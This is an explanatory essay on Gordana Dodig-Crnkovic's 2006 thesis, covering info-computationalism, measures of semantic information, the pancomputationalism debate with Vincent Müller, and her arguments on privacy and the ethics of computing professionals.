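# Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic's 2006 thesis on the meaning of information and the ethics of computing

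## What is the thesis, and what did it set out to answer?

*Investigations into Information Semantics and Ethics of Computing* is the doctoral thesis in computer science that Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic defended at Mälardalen University, Sweden, in 2006. It belongs to the philosophy of information, a field that the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had named and outlined a few years earlier. People in this field study what information is and apply informational methods to older philosophical problems.

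The first part of the thesis is about meaning. Dodig-Crnkovic combines the claim that every physical process is a computation (pancomputationalism) with the claim that the physical world fundamentally consists of information (paninformationalism). In the combined view, info-computationalism, information is the world's structure and computation is how that structure changes. She uses this view to try to explain how signals come to mean something to an organism or a machine. The second part is about ethics, mainly privacy and surveillance, and about what computing professionals should do to make their systems trustworthy. Dodig-Crnkovic holds that the two parts belong together.

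### Author, supervisors and opponent

Dodig-Crnkovic came to the subject from physics, and the 2006 doctorate was her second. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists several physics degrees from Zagreb, the last a 1988 doctorate titled "On Alpha Decay", and a 2002 master's degree in computer science from Mälardalen, for a thesis on computer science as seen from the theory of science.

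Two computer scientists at Mälardalen supervised the thesis, Björn Lisper as main advisor and Jan Gustafsson as co-advisor. Lars-Göran Johansson of Uppsala University advised on the philosophy. Before publication, Dodig-Crnkovic presented the two halves of the work to separate seminars in Uppsala. She presented the material on meaning to the theoretical philosophy seminar in 2002 and again in September 2005, and the material on privacy to the practical philosophy seminar a month later.

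Floridi posed the open problems that the thesis addresses, and he later examined it. In January 2004 he gave the opening lecture of a Swedish national course in the philosophy of computer science, according to the programme that Dodig-Crnkovic (2006) reproduced in *Bildning*, a set of conference slides on general education. In her acknowledgements, Dodig-Crnkovic credits the work on this course with making her aware of those problems. Floridi then came to Västerås as the opponent, the scholar who examines a Swedish doctoral candidate in public, according to the thesis's catalogue entry at Chalmers University of Technology.

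### The kappa and the five papers

Swedish doctoral students in the sciences often submit a set of papers with an introductory essay, called the kappa, that frames them. Dodig-Crnkovic's kappa is about a hundred pages long, not counting the bibliography, and is followed by five papers, lettered A to E.

Paper A, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2003, is about the model of science that philosophers have in mind when they write about science. For most of the twentieth century that model was physics, which Popper, Carnap and Kuhn had all studied. Dodig-Crnkovic argues that computing is taking over this role. She considers it "scientific" in a different way, because it builds on mathematics and logic, borrows from biology, overlaps with psychology and philosophy in artificial intelligence, and produces things that act in the world as well as descriptions of it. She complains that specialisation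 has made research communities like villages cut off by mountains. Computing, she says, could reconnect them in a "new Renaissance" of the sciences and humanities with the human being at its centre. This is more a programme than an argument, since a field can touch many others without being able to unite them, and a similar claim could be made for economics or statistics. But the paper does explain why a computer scientist thought she should write about both meaning and values in the same book.

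Paper B presents meaning as a product of interactive computation, which exchanges inputs and outputs with its environment while it runs. In 2006 Dodig-Crnkovic had only submitted this paper. One with a very similar title, *Semantics of Information as Interactive Computation*, appeared in the proceedings of a workshop in Kaiserslautern in 2008. Paper C, from a 2006 volume on model-based reasoning, examines what makes a model of a system valid and what that implies about information and truth. Papers D and E, in the ethical half of the thesis, cover privacy and surveillance in a networked society and at work. She wrote Paper D with Virginia Horniak.

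Two versions of the thesis are online. The one on the research site Typeset has the abstract that Mälardalen University lists for *Investigations into Information Semantics and Ethics of Computing*. The other, in an open archive of philosophy papers, has a different abstract and chapter division and appears to be an earlier draft. It cannot be much earlier, because its acknowledgements are dated September 2006, Dodig-Crnkovic told a mailing list on 12 September that the thesis was online, and the university lists the thesis under October.

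The abstracts also differ in substance. In the draft, Dodig-Crnkovic includes ethics because a pragmatist approach centred on agency "necessarily entails the analysis of values and ethics". In the official version, she refers instead to "the necessity of ethical judgment in rational agency" and adds that pancomputationalism does not require the world to be digital at its lowest level. Quotations from the body of the thesis and chapter numbers follow the archived draft because it includes the five papers in full.

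### Measuring information

The problems that Dodig-Crnkovic inherited make sense only against two attempts to put a number on information.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published his theory of communication in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* ranks it as the quantitative approach with the most influence among philosophers. Take a source that emits messages, each with its own probability p. The average information per message, in bits, is

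H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

The term log₂(1/p) grows as p shrinks, so a rare message carries more information than a common one, and the sum weights each message by how often it occurs. A fair coin yields 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47 bits per toss, because most tosses bring the expected result. The formula does not include meaning, so eight equally likely weather reports and eight equally likely strings of gibberish both come to 3 bits. The omission was deliberate, because an engineer who designs a telephone line needs to know how much will pass through it but doesn't need to understand the calls.

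Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wanted a measure of semantic information, which is information considered for what it means. Their idea, from the early 1950s, was that a statement is informative to the extent that it rules possibilities out. Let p(S) be the logical probability of a statement S, roughly the share of all possible states of the world in which S is true. They defined two measures:

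cont(S) = 1 − p(S)

inf(S) = −log₂ p(S)

Suppose that the world consists of three yes-or-no facts, whether it is raining, whether it is windy and whether it is freezing, and that all eight combinations are equally likely. "It is raining, windy and freezing" is true in one combination, so its probability is 1/8, its cont is 0.875 and its inf is 3 bits. "It is raining or windy or freezing" is true in seven, so its cont is 0.125 and its inf is about 0.19 bits. A tautology such as "it is raining or it is not" rules out no combinations and scores zero on both measures. There are two measures because they add up differently. "It is raining" has an inf of 1 bit and a cont of 0.5, as do "it is windy" and "it is freezing". Together, the three statements have an inf of 3 bits, which is the sum of their separate infs, but a cont of 0.875, which is less than the sum of their separate conts.

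No combination makes "it is raining and it is not raining" true, so its probability is 0. Its cont is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and its inf has no finite value. By these measures, a contradiction is the most informative statement possible. Floridi named this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), he traced it to the decision to measure information by probabilities and consider truth only afterwards. His own theory starts from truth-values and counts a statement as factual information only if it is true. He scores a statement by its distance θ from the actual situation and sets its informativeness at 1 − θ². A statement that fits the situation exactly has a distance of 0 and scores 1. Tautologies and contradictions are at the two ends of the scale, +1 and −1 respectively, and both score 0.

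The remedy is still disputed. Coghill (2025) argues in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* that it fails to remove the paradox even on Floridi's own terms.

Dodig-Crnkovic also discusses a "Bar-Hillel semantic paradox", but she ties it to negatively relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a statement less probable. If evidence lowers the probability of a statement from 1/2 to 1/8, its inf rises from 1 bit to 3, so the statement becomes more informative as the case for it gets worse. This is odd but hardly a paradox, because a claim that goes against the evidence would be more surprising if it turned out true. The two cases coincide only when the evidence refutes the statement outright and its probability falls to 0.

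The thesis departs from the standard account on this point. Floridi requires information to be true in response to the problem with contradictions. A reader who knows only the version with negative evidence will not see what problem the requirement was meant to solve, which matters because Dodig-Crnkovic goes on to dispute the requirement.

### Floridi's eighteen problems

In 2001 Floridi gave a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University about the problems the new field should work on. He modeled it on the twenty-three open problems that David Hilbert put to mathematicians in 1900. The published version, *Open Problems in the Philosophy of Information* (Floridi, 2004), has eighteen problems in five groups.

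| Group | What the problems ask |
|---|---|
| Analysis (1–3) | What information is; what its dynamics are; whether one unified theory of it is possible |
| Semantics (4–7) | How data acquire meaning; how meaningful data acquire truth-values; whether information can explain truth; whether it can explain meaning |
| Intelligence (8–14) | Whether cognition and natural intelligence are open to analysis as information processing; whether natural intelligence could exist in non-biological form; whether an informational approach can solve the mind-body problem; how to check information if there is only more information to check it against; whether epistemology should rest on a theory of information; whether science reduces to information modelling |
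| Nature (15–17) | Whether information is a category of its own beside matter and mind; whether it exists in the world apart from creatures that can extract it; whether the universe itself consists of information |
| Values (18) | Whether computer ethics has a philosophical foundation |

Problems 4, 5, 7 and 18 bear most directly on the thesis. The fourth is "How can data acquire their meaning?" Floridi uses "data" to mean bare differences, marks or signals without an interpretation. He connects the question with Stevan Harnad's puzzle of how symbols could mean something to a machine that manipulates them by shape alone, and not only to the people who read its output.

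In the fifth problem, which follows from the fourth, Floridi asks how meaningful data come to be true or false. The seventh is "Can information explain meaning?", and it reflects the hope of grounding meaning, at least in part, in something objective that does not depend on minds or languages. When Dodig-Crnkovic restates the list in her first chapter, she asks instead whether "information theory" can explain meaning. This small change is unfortunate because many readers take that phrase to mean Shannon's theory, which leaves meaning out by design.

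Under the first problem, Floridi distinguishes three kinds of information. Information can be a pattern in the world, like the rings in a tree trunk, which are neither true nor false. It can be about the world, like a sentence, or it can be an instruction for making something, like a gene. Paninformationalism is a claim about patterns in the world, but problems 4 to 7 concern information about the world. Because Dodig-Crnkovic's theory begins with patterns, it has to explain how some of them come to be about anything.

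Dodig-Crnkovic answers all eighteen problems in about five pages of Chapter 5. Floridi did not answer them in his article, where he warned against attempting everything at once. Her replies are so short that they can only state her positions, and the arguments have to come from the rest of the kappa and the papers. She and Wolfgang Hofkirchner returned to the list in *Floridi's "Open Problems in Philosophy of Information", Ten Years Later* (2011) to review what the field had achieved and what remained unsolved.

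The official abstract names a "unified dual-aspect theory" of computation and information as the main contribution of the thesis. Floridi, the opponent at Dodig-Crnkovic's defence, had already published doubts on two points, and one was that he did not expect a unified theory. In discussing the third problem, he sides with those who think the various concepts of information are connected but cannot be reduced to one, and he adds that appealing to "family resemblance" among them only acknowledges the difficulty.

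Floridi also doubts pancomputationalism itself. He writes that one can present anything, even a building, a volcano, a forest or a dinner, as an information system at a suitable level of description. Anyone who holds that all physical systems compute must therefore explain what it would be for a physical system not to compute. A white raven would refute the statement that all ravens are black, but Floridi could find nothing that would refute pancomputationalism in the same way. He also asks those who analyse cognition as information processing to specify which cognition, which processing and which level of description they mean, and to show that the level is adequate. Dodig-Crnkovic's restatement keeps the phrase "at some level of abstraction" but omits this request. Although the objection does not prove pancomputationalism false, it raises the suspicion that the view is true of everything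 because it excludes nothing, which is also why a tautology carries no information on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures.

In the eighteenth problem, "Does computer ethics have a philosophical foundation?", Floridi asks whether computers raise moral issues that need their own theory or only ordinary moral issues that happen to involve computers. He had decided to leave out questions about the foundations of disciplines but made an exception for this one. He links his other problems to one another, connecting the grounding of data to the place of information in nature, and truth to the theory of science, but his discussion of computer ethics refers to none of them. Ethics takes up much more of the thesis, with a chapter of nearly thirty pages and two of the five papers. Dodig-Crnkovic presents it as a consequence of her approach to meaning, a connection she added to Floridi's programme.

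## How does the thesis explain meaning?

Dodig-Crnkovic starts with what the physical world is made of and works up to how an organism comes to understand anything. The first part of her account is info-computationalism. The second is a theory of agents (organisms, people, programs or robots that act towards goals), and it depends on the first part less than she suggests.

### Structure and change

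In Dodig-Crnkovic's view, the arrangement of molecules in a melting ice cube at any instant is information, and the way that arrangement changes according to physical laws is computation. Nobody has to observe the arrangement or program the change for this to hold. In Paper B she calls information a "still picture" of a computation in progress.

Information and computation require each other. Without structure there would be nothing to process, and every structure results from earlier processing. Dodig-Crnkovic compares the pair to wave and particle in physics, but the comparison is loose. An experiment that reveals which path an electron takes destroys the interference pattern that shows its wave-like side, so physicists cannot fully observe both at once. But anyone can record both the arrangement of the ice cube and the way it changes, so information and computation are more like position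 and movement.

The definitions are also circular, since the thesis defines information as what computation produces and computation as the processing of information. Dodig-Crnkovic ties both to something outside the circle by calling them two manifestations of matter and energy, but she may only have renamed physical states "information" and physical change "computation".

*A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009) is a written debate in which Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at Anatolia College in Greece, is the sceptic. Its introduction sets four principles of the old mechanistic world view beside four info-computational ones. Mechanists hold that reality consists of physical structures and their motion, and that laws govern the changes. The info-computational versions replace "physical structures" with "information" and "motion" with "computation", and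 keep the laws. The other two pairs differ in substance. Mechanists derive all the properties of a whole from its parts, whereas info-computationalists expect new properties to emerge in the whole. Mechanists also place the observer outside the system, while info-computationalists count the observer as part of it. A biologist could accept both changes without describing a cell's chemistry as computation.

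Earlier versions of pancomputationalism were more specific. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, suggested in 1967 that the universe computes its own behaviour, possibly on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each update repeatedly by a simple rule that depends only on their neighbours. Stephen Wolfram and Edward Fredkin developed the idea, and both assumed that the universe is discrete, with smallest steps of space and time. If physics turned out to be continuous, that would undermine their versions.

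Dodig-Crnkovic avoids this risk by pointing out that analogue computers work with continuous quantities such as voltages, so a continuous universe could compute too. She adds that living cells need both discrete and continuous processes, because DNA is a discrete code while protein folding is continuous. Floridi preferred to give up the digital universe and describe reality as structure alone. In the dialogue with Müller, Dodig-Crnkovic replies that this is like describing a verb with a noun, which is possible but loses something. But her own solution requires her to supply a new definition of "computation", because the exact one Alan Turing gave in the 1930s does not cover continuous processes.

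### From structure to meaning

Structure alone does not give something meaning. An ice cube has structure, but it isn't about anything. Dodig-Crnkovic also rejects the simplest account of what more is needed, that a representation is about whatever it corresponds to in the world. The argument comes from Mark Bickhard, an American theorist of cognition. When someone sees a desk, the state of their brain corresponds to the desk. But it also corresponds to its other causes, including the light that reached their eyes, the surface that reflected the light, the desk as it was a moment earlier and the work of whoever built it. Correspondence alone therefore doesn't explain why the brain state is about the desk. Anyone who picks the desk from this list must already know what the brain state represents, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

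In Chapter 3, Dodig-Crnkovic remarks that a Turing machine, an idealised rule-following device, presupposes a human who poses the questions, provides the material and interprets the answers. That person gives the output its meaning. If a machine is to mean anything by its own states, the interpretation has to happen inside it.

Dodig-Crnkovic explains meaning by what an agent does with a signal. Her example is a cat, which is a pet to a human and a monster to a mouse. Suppose the mouse sees a shape move. The pattern of light on its retina is data. When the mouse's brain relates the pattern to memories of earlier encounters, the data become information. The mouse's goal is to stay alive, and it expects the shape to pounce, so it runs. Running changes what it sees next, and the process repeats. The cat's owner may receive much the same pattern of light but has different memories, wants company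 and expects purring, and so strokes the cat. The meaning of the cat lies in these different uses, and neither the mouse nor the owner is mistaken about it.

This partly solves the problem of the desk. The mouse's response is about the cat, not the light, because what the cat does next will decide whether the anticipation was correct. Goals narrow down what a signal means but don't always settle it. The response could be about cats, predators in general, or anything large that moves quickly, because these usually occur together in a mouse's life and running is the right response to all of them.

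An analogy in Paper C also leaves out goals. Dodig-Crnkovic borrows it from Tom Stonier, who compared data to fleece, information to yarn, knowledge to cloth and wisdom to a garment cut from the cloth. Each step takes work and adds organisation, but organisation alone does not turn fleece into a coat. Somebody has to want a coat, and that goal plays the same role as the mouse's wish to stay alive in the other example.

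Paper B uses logical games to give a more formal version of the same idea. Consider the sentence "every lock has a key that opens it". One player, traditionally called Abelard, chooses a lock, and the other, Eloise, has to find a key that opens it. The sentence is true if Eloise has a strategy that wins whichever lock Abelard chooses. Dodig-Crnkovic likes such games because they include the environment as a player, and the system must respond to its moves as they come.

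The logician Wilfrid Hodges asked what Eloise is trying to achieve, because the game explains little unless winning is something an agent could want. Jaakko Hintikka answered that Eloise is oneself, searching for things, and Abelard is Nature, which one can never rely on. Hodges found this unconvincing because Nature's motives are irrelevant. Dodig-Crnkovic sides with Hintikka and considers the picture fruitful for biology. She is right that it suits a foraging animal. But Hodges's question applies to her whole theory, because a game specifies what counts as winning but not why anyone would want to win. Evolution can explain why a mouse would. For a robot, the obvious source of the goal is the engineer who built it, and then some of the meaning would still come from outside the machine.

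The thesis treats robots as agents, but in the later dialogue Dodig-Crnkovic writes that symbols appear "always in relation with living organisms". If symbols require that relation, a robot's symbols have meaning only for the people around it.

### Truth as agreement

Dodig-Crnkovic stresses that the information in the loop need not be true. Floridi defines information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful, and in Paper C she argues for dropping the requirement of truth. Her main example is Columbus, who had largely wrong information about his route to India and reached America because of a mixture of true and false beliefs. She also considers the change from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's. One can say what is true within either theory, but truth was not well defined for people working between the two, who had a mixture of old and new concepts.

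Dodig-Crnkovic prefers to ask whether a model is valid, meaning accurate enough for its purpose within its domain. A map of an underground railway is valid for working out where to change trains, but not for estimating how long a walk will take. In her account, truth is an agreement that agents reach by comparing their models and settling on a common one, and they can revise it later.

Another of Dodig-Crnkovic's examples, a weather forecast, shows the disagreement with Floridi most clearly. If forecasters predict on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, Dodig-Crnkovic counts the forecast as information on Monday, because people can already act on it. On Floridi's definition, whether it is information depends on whether it rains, which nobody knows yet. This seems awkward, but Floridi could answer that people also accept banknotes without knowing whether they are genuine, and that doesn't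 make a forgery money. Floridi can also agree that false beliefs sometimes lead to discoveries, as in the Columbus example, and still refuse to call them information. Dodig-Crnkovic acknowledges that his definition covers only declarative statements about the world, so it was not meant for the signals inside a mouse.

Her better argument is in Paper B. Large databases nearly always contain contradictions, because people make mistakes when they enter data and the data come from different sources. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single pair of conflicting entries would let the computer derive any answer to any question. Real systems therefore need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. An agent in the world also has to reason with material that is partly false. This is a good reason to study how agents use falsehoods, but it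 does not show that truth is agreement.

Paper C contains material that counts against the agreement view. Dodig-Crnkovic appeals to Karl Popper's notion of truthlikeness, on which a false theory can still be closer to the truth than its predecessor. This requires truth to be independent of opinion. Galileo's account of falling bodies was closer to the truth than Aristotle's even while most scholars agreed with Aristotle. Her own loop offers a more suitable standard. A mouse that treats a sleeping cat as a rock will find out that it was wrong when its anticipation fails, whether or not other mice agree.

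### What interaction adds to computing

In the abstract of the archived draft, Dodig-Crnkovic says her results show the need to take computing beyond "the Turing-Church limit". In her conclusions, she grants that every computation is equivalent to a Turing machine at the lowest level. These statements conflict unless "beyond" has more than one meaning.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. It receives its whole input at the start, works alone and, if it succeeds, stops with an answer. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that this model describes most modern computing poorly. For example, a car's navigation system gives an instruction, the driver misses the turn and the system must work out a new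 route. The later input depends on the earlier output, the driver is part of the process, and there is no final answer. Dodig-Crnkovic adopts this account in Paper B and adds the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan's criteria for computation in nature: it should respond in time, handle a wide range of situations including new ones, adapt, and keep working despite noise and damage.

These differences are real, and they matter for her theory of meaning because the mouse's loop is interactive in this sense. But they do not mean that the device can calculate anything new. Between one input and the next, the navigation system combines the new input with what is in its memory and produces an output, which a Turing machine could also do. Goldin and Wegner's own formal model, the persistent Turing machine, is a Turing machine that keeps its memory from one input to the next. An interactive system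 can produce a sequence that no Turing machine working alone could produce, but so can a program that only copies keystrokes to the screen, if the person at the keyboard types an uncomputable sequence.

Dodig-Crnkovic also cites proposals for hypercomputation, which is meant to exceed the limit in the strict sense. One proposal uses neural networks whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. A single such number could encode the answers to problems that no Turing machine can solve, but someone would have to set the connection to exactly the right number, and no known instrument could read all its digits.

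Another proposal is Mark Burgin's inductive Turing machine. In the dialogue, Dodig-Crnkovic argues that it is more powerful than any Turing machine even though it uses no infinite objects. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. An inductive machine can write "no", run the program and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. After a finite number of steps the answer is correct and stays correct, but as long as it is "no", the user cannot tell whether it is final. In Paper B, she compares this to learning from experience, where one stops at some point for practical reasons. The comparison is fair, but it describes a machine that revises a provisional answer, which ordinary computers can also do.

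In the dialogue, Müller objects that the new kinds of computing either do what a Turing machine does or are not digital computing at all, and in the second case he asks why anyone should call them computing. Dodig-Crnkovic answers that she is generalising from the manipulation of discrete symbols to any manipulation of symbols or physical objects that follows physical or logical laws. Everything that obeys the laws of physics then computes, so pancomputationalism is true by definition.

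### Müller's objections

Floridi had already complained that nobody could say what a counterexample to pancomputationalism would look like. Müller tried to find out which claim its supporters were making. The main versions that he distinguishes in the dialogue are these, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Müller's name | The claim |
|---|---|
| Strong pancomputationalism | The universe is a computer |
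| Pancomputationalism | All processes are computational processes |
| Anti-realist weak | All processes can be described as computational, because being computational is nothing more than being described so |
| Realist weak | All processes can be described as computational, because this is useful in scientific theory |
| Metaphorical | All processes can be described as if they were computational |

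Dodig-Crnkovic accepts every version except the metaphorical one, which she would accept if "metaphor" were replaced with "model". She says pancomputationalists intend the strong version. But the strong version is inconsistent with the anti-realist one, because if stars were computing before anyone existed to describe them, then being computational is more than being described in a certain way.

Müller had objected to the strong version in an earlier paper, *Pancomputationalism* (Müller 2014, written in 2008), which considers whether the world is a computer or can only be described as one. According to its abstract, the first reading makes physical facts depend on computational ones, which Müller regards as absurd, and the world itself does not determine whether the second is correct.

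In the dialogue, Müller explains why the first reading troubles him. The same program can run on different hardware. If its output is "0", one machine may represent this by a switch in position A and another by something else. The computation determines the "0" but not the position of the switch, so the switch must have a physical cause. Dodig-Crnkovic replies that computers obviously make things happen, since a "0" can launch a rocket if an engineer connects it to the controls. Müller agrees that running computers have effects but denies that the computation causes them. His argument seems stronger. She also insists that all computation has a physical form. That would give computation causal powers, but only because "computation" would then be another name for a physical process.

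He generally charges that she claims the strong thesis but defends the weak one. The 2006 papers fit this charge. In Paper B, Dodig-Crnkovic says that it is "of no interest" whether the universe really is like a computer, because what matters is how productive computational models are. Yet when she answers Floridi's seventeenth problem, whether the universe consists of information, she makes an informational universe the fundamental claim of the work. The paper's answer is yes, "under the assumption of paninformationalism", which already assumes that the universe consists of information.

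Her explanation of meaning doesn't depend on the strong claim. The mouse needs senses, memory, a goal and the ability to anticipate, whatever the universe is made of. But without the strong claim, she would lose the continuous account from physics to meaning and much of the reason for calling her theory unified.

When Müller asks what evidence would count against the view, Dodig-Crnkovic compares it to atomism. The ancient atomists were wrong in detail, since atoms have parts and the vacuum is not empty, but their idea guided research for centuries. She considers info-computationalism a research programme of this kind, which will die out if it proves unproductive, and she quotes the poet Novalis: "Theories are nets: only he who casts will catch." The comparison helps her case less than she intends, because atomism became a scientific theory when chemists and physicists used it to predict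 quantities they could measure, and Müller was asking for predictions of that sort.

She says that the discovery of a process nobody could understand as computation would refute pancomputationalism. She considers writing a poem as a likely candidate, but dismisses it on the grounds that it is a series of computational processes at the level of neurons. That assumes the point in dispute. But elsewhere in the dialogue she says that a process counts as computation only if there is a model or mechanism that makes its behaviour predictable. This condition could exclude radioactive decay, which she doesn't discuss. Identical radioactive atoms decay at different times, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics nothing determines when a particular one will decay. Either such a decay is not a computation, and pancomputationalism is false, or statistical predictability is enough, and she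 would have to explain why.

Dodig-Crnkovic has acknowledged the force of the criticism. In a comment on the blog post *Pancomputationalism: Origins of a Neologism*, she recalled a 2007 discussion in which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini opposed her enthusiasm for the view with "many good arguments". She added that a change of paradigm is hard to capture in existing theories. Philosophers are still working on the question. It is central to *The Physical Signature of Computation*, a book by Neal Anderson and Piccinini, according to the post *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*. They are especially concerned with the "unlimited" version, on which every physical system performs every computation, so a rock would be running every program. Dodig-Crnkovic holds the more modest view that each process carries out its own computation.

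## How does the thesis get from meaning to ethics, and what does it ask of computing professionals?

Dodig-Crnkovic gives her reason for including ethics in a few sentences of her first chapter. In steps, the argument is:

1. Meaning comes from acting in the world, as the meaning of the cat comes from what the mouse does about it.
2. Action always aims at a goal.
3. An agent with goals prefers some outcomes to others, so it has values.
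4. An account of meaning must therefore include ethics.

The first three steps fit her theory of agents well enough. The trouble is the move to the last one.

### From preferences to morality

The argument needs "values" to mean what an agent wants in step 3, but what an agent ought to respect in step 4. An amoeba, for example, has preferences in a thin sense, because it moves towards food and away from harmful chemicals, yet nobody thinks it acts rightly or wrongly. Dodig-Crnkovic can't easily exclude it from her theory, because she is drawn to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's view that even the simplest organisms have cognition and produce meaning through their metabolism.

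In section 6.1, Dodig-Crnkovic adds a condition that would exclude the amoeba. She borrows the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between describing how people think about the world and trying to produce a better way of thinking. Anyone who tries to improve things has to choose freely between alternatives, and since the alternatives are not equally good, she says, the choice implies ethical judgement. But a traveller who takes the quicker of two routes to the station also chooses freely between unequal alternatives, and that choice is usually not a moral one. It becomes moral if, say, the quicker route means driving through a crowd. To reach ethics, the argument also needs other people and a reason to care what happens to them. Knowing that others have goals is not enough, since a cat can use its knowledge of where a mouse wants to go to catch it.

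Section 6.1 is also shorter than it looks, because in the archived draft it switches abruptly to several paragraphs about merging software systems, which seem to come from a different thesis.

A passage by the philosopher Stephen Stich, which Dodig-Crnkovic quotes in Chapter 5, makes the gap harder to close. Stich explains that pragmatists judge a way of reasoning by how well it gets people what they value. He calls this "thoroughly relativistic", because reasoning that is good for one person may be poor for someone with different values. Dodig-Crnkovic doesn't reply to this. Stich is writing about reasoning, not ethics, but the problem carries over if ethics is supposed to come from the same values. A manager who values control and a clerk who values being left alone could both reason well by their own standards, and the theory wouldn't settle which of them should give way. When Dodig-Crnkovic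 turns to privacy, she appeals to human dignity as an absolute value, which she cannot derive from anyone's preferences.

Dodig-Crnkovic gives a simpler argument in section 1.5, where she lists the contributions of the thesis. She argues that computing has ethical aspects because computers built into machines have direct practical consequences. This is true, and it is reason enough for programmers to study ethics. But the same argument applies equally to bridges and medicines, and it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning.

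Her treatment of Floridi's eighteenth problem does not derive ethics from meaning either. In Chapter 6 she reports, but does not settle, the debate about whether computer ethics needs a theory of its own. Her version of the problem also asks what computer ethics can contribute to ethics in general. On that question she follows two philosophers of computing, James Moor and Philip Brey, who make the modest and credible claim that new technology can expose gaps in existing moral theory. Her example is privacy, which needed more attention from moral philosophers once computers had changed the boundary between private and public.

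### Privacy as personal integrity

The Swedish term for "privacy" literally means "personal integrity", which Dodig-Crnkovic thinks is a better name for what privacy protects. She divides it into two rights.

The right to one's own identity includes control over how others use the personal information one has given them. It also covers anonymity, as when people answer a survey on the condition that nobody can trace their answers to them. The right to one's own space applies to homes, diaries, letters and disk space. Dodig-Crnkovic uses the home to show that society draws the boundaries of private space. Residents choose whom to invite, but the law allows the police to enter without consent in special circumstances.

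The right to one's own identity needs limits too. In Paper D, Dodig-Crnkovic and Horniak give individuals "priority" in defining who they are. They consider the objection that privacy helps people hide the truth about themselves for social or economic gain, and reply that everyone plays different roles. An executive, for example, behaves one way at the office and another with the children. This reply defends people who act differently in different company, but not an accountant who hides a conviction for embezzlement from a new employer.

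Dodig-Crnkovic grounds both rights morally in Immanuel Kant's idea that human beings are ends in themselves. This gives them a dignity that others must respect, no matter what they would gain by ignoring it. She illustrates this with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Joseph K. and never tell him the charge. His situation is so bad less because somebody has information about him than because he cannot see or answer it.

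The practical rules she recommends for this are the fair information practices of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Under these rules, an organisation should collect only limited data, keep the data accurate and secure, state its purpose and use the data only for that purpose. It should be open about its practices and accountable for them, and people should be able to see and correct what it holds about them. Dodig-Crnkovic accepts exceptions, since the police cannot always show suspects their files. She also points out that data protection law concentrates on large databases, so a camera that records nothing may fall outside the law and still invade someone's privacy.

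Almost none of this depends on a theory of information. Kant's argument is about persons. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Dodig-Crnkovic quotes, has protected privacy, home and correspondence since 1948. The OECD's rules don't depend on what the universe is made of either.

The closest link between the two halves of the thesis is Floridi's 2005 idea that each person is "constituted by his or her information". If so, a breach of privacy is a form of aggression against the person, more like an assault than a burglary. Dodig-Crnkovic says that he makes "a strong point", but info-computationalism does little to support it. Under info-computationalism, everything consists of information, including the melting ice cube, and photographing an ice cube does not harm it. The argument also relies on two kinds of information that Floridi himself had separated. A person's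 body is a pattern in the world, whereas their medical file is information about them, so copying the file does not change that pattern. Dodig-Crnkovic would probably have to return to dignity to explain why copying the file wrongs the patient.

Paper D contains a more promising link that Dodig-Crnkovic does not develop. She and Horniak warn that people may misjudge someone when they take personal information out of its context. Her theory of meaning predicts this. A colleague who receives the message "I'll kill him if he's late again" reads it as a joke, while a manager searching for threats reads it as possible evidence, because the two have different goals and memories. The theory would therefore support the OECD rule that organisations should use data only for its original purpose. It explains how the harm comes about, but not why the manager should care about it.

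### The specialist as doctor

Dodig-Crnkovic thinks privacy rules will not work without trust. People trust railway timetables when they plan a journey and drug companies when they take a pill. She cites the ethicist Lawrence Hinman, who lists trust, caring for children and the prohibition of murder as three core values found in all cultures.

Dodig-Crnkovic compares the computing specialist with a doctor. Most users cannot check how someone has configured their network or what it does with their messages, just as most patients cannot check a diagnosis. This difference in knowledge gives both kinds of specialist power over laypeople. She therefore applies medicine's duty of informed consent to computing, so specialists should explain what a system does with people's data and ask permission before using that data.

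But Dodig-Crnkovic does not want users simply to trust the experts, because blind faith in technology has proved unjustified. She recommends participatory design, which began in Scandinavia and gives the people who will work with a system a say in how it is built. She also quotes the computer scientist Mark Weiser's rule that inventors of dangerous technology should build in every safeguard they can imagine, then tell the world that they are doing something dangerous.

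The comparison with doctors has limits. *Consequences of Computing*, a framework for teaching the subject, points out that computing staff often work on a small part of a larger system and have little knowledge of the rest or control over it. That makes them more like accountants or engineers. A patient is also usually the doctor's client, while the people whose data a system handles may have had no part in ordering it. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, list obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public, and these can conflict. For example, an employer pays a programmer to write software that monitors staff, but the employees have to trust the programmer, as they would a company doctor.

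Dodig-Crnkovic wanted universities to prepare students for such conflicts. Between 2003 and 2006 she published several papers on teaching professional ethics to computing students, including one in Swedish and another, *Professional Ethics in Software Engineering Curricula*, with Ivica Crnkovic. Swedish universities largely followed the model curriculum of the American computing societies ACM and IEEE, which made professional ethics compulsory, but she complained at a 2006 conference that the ethics was "as a rule absent". Students studied theory of science and research methods instead.

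Her own course at Mälardalen shows what she thought was missing. It had fifteen sessions in the autumn of 2003. The early ones introduced the main moral theories, and in most of the later ones students presented cases on subjects including whistle-blowing, risk, intellectual property and computer games. A guest lecture on nursing and medical ethics came just before the session on privacy. One of the two students scheduled to present the privacy cases was called Virginia, very likely the Virginia Horniak who later co-wrote Paper D.

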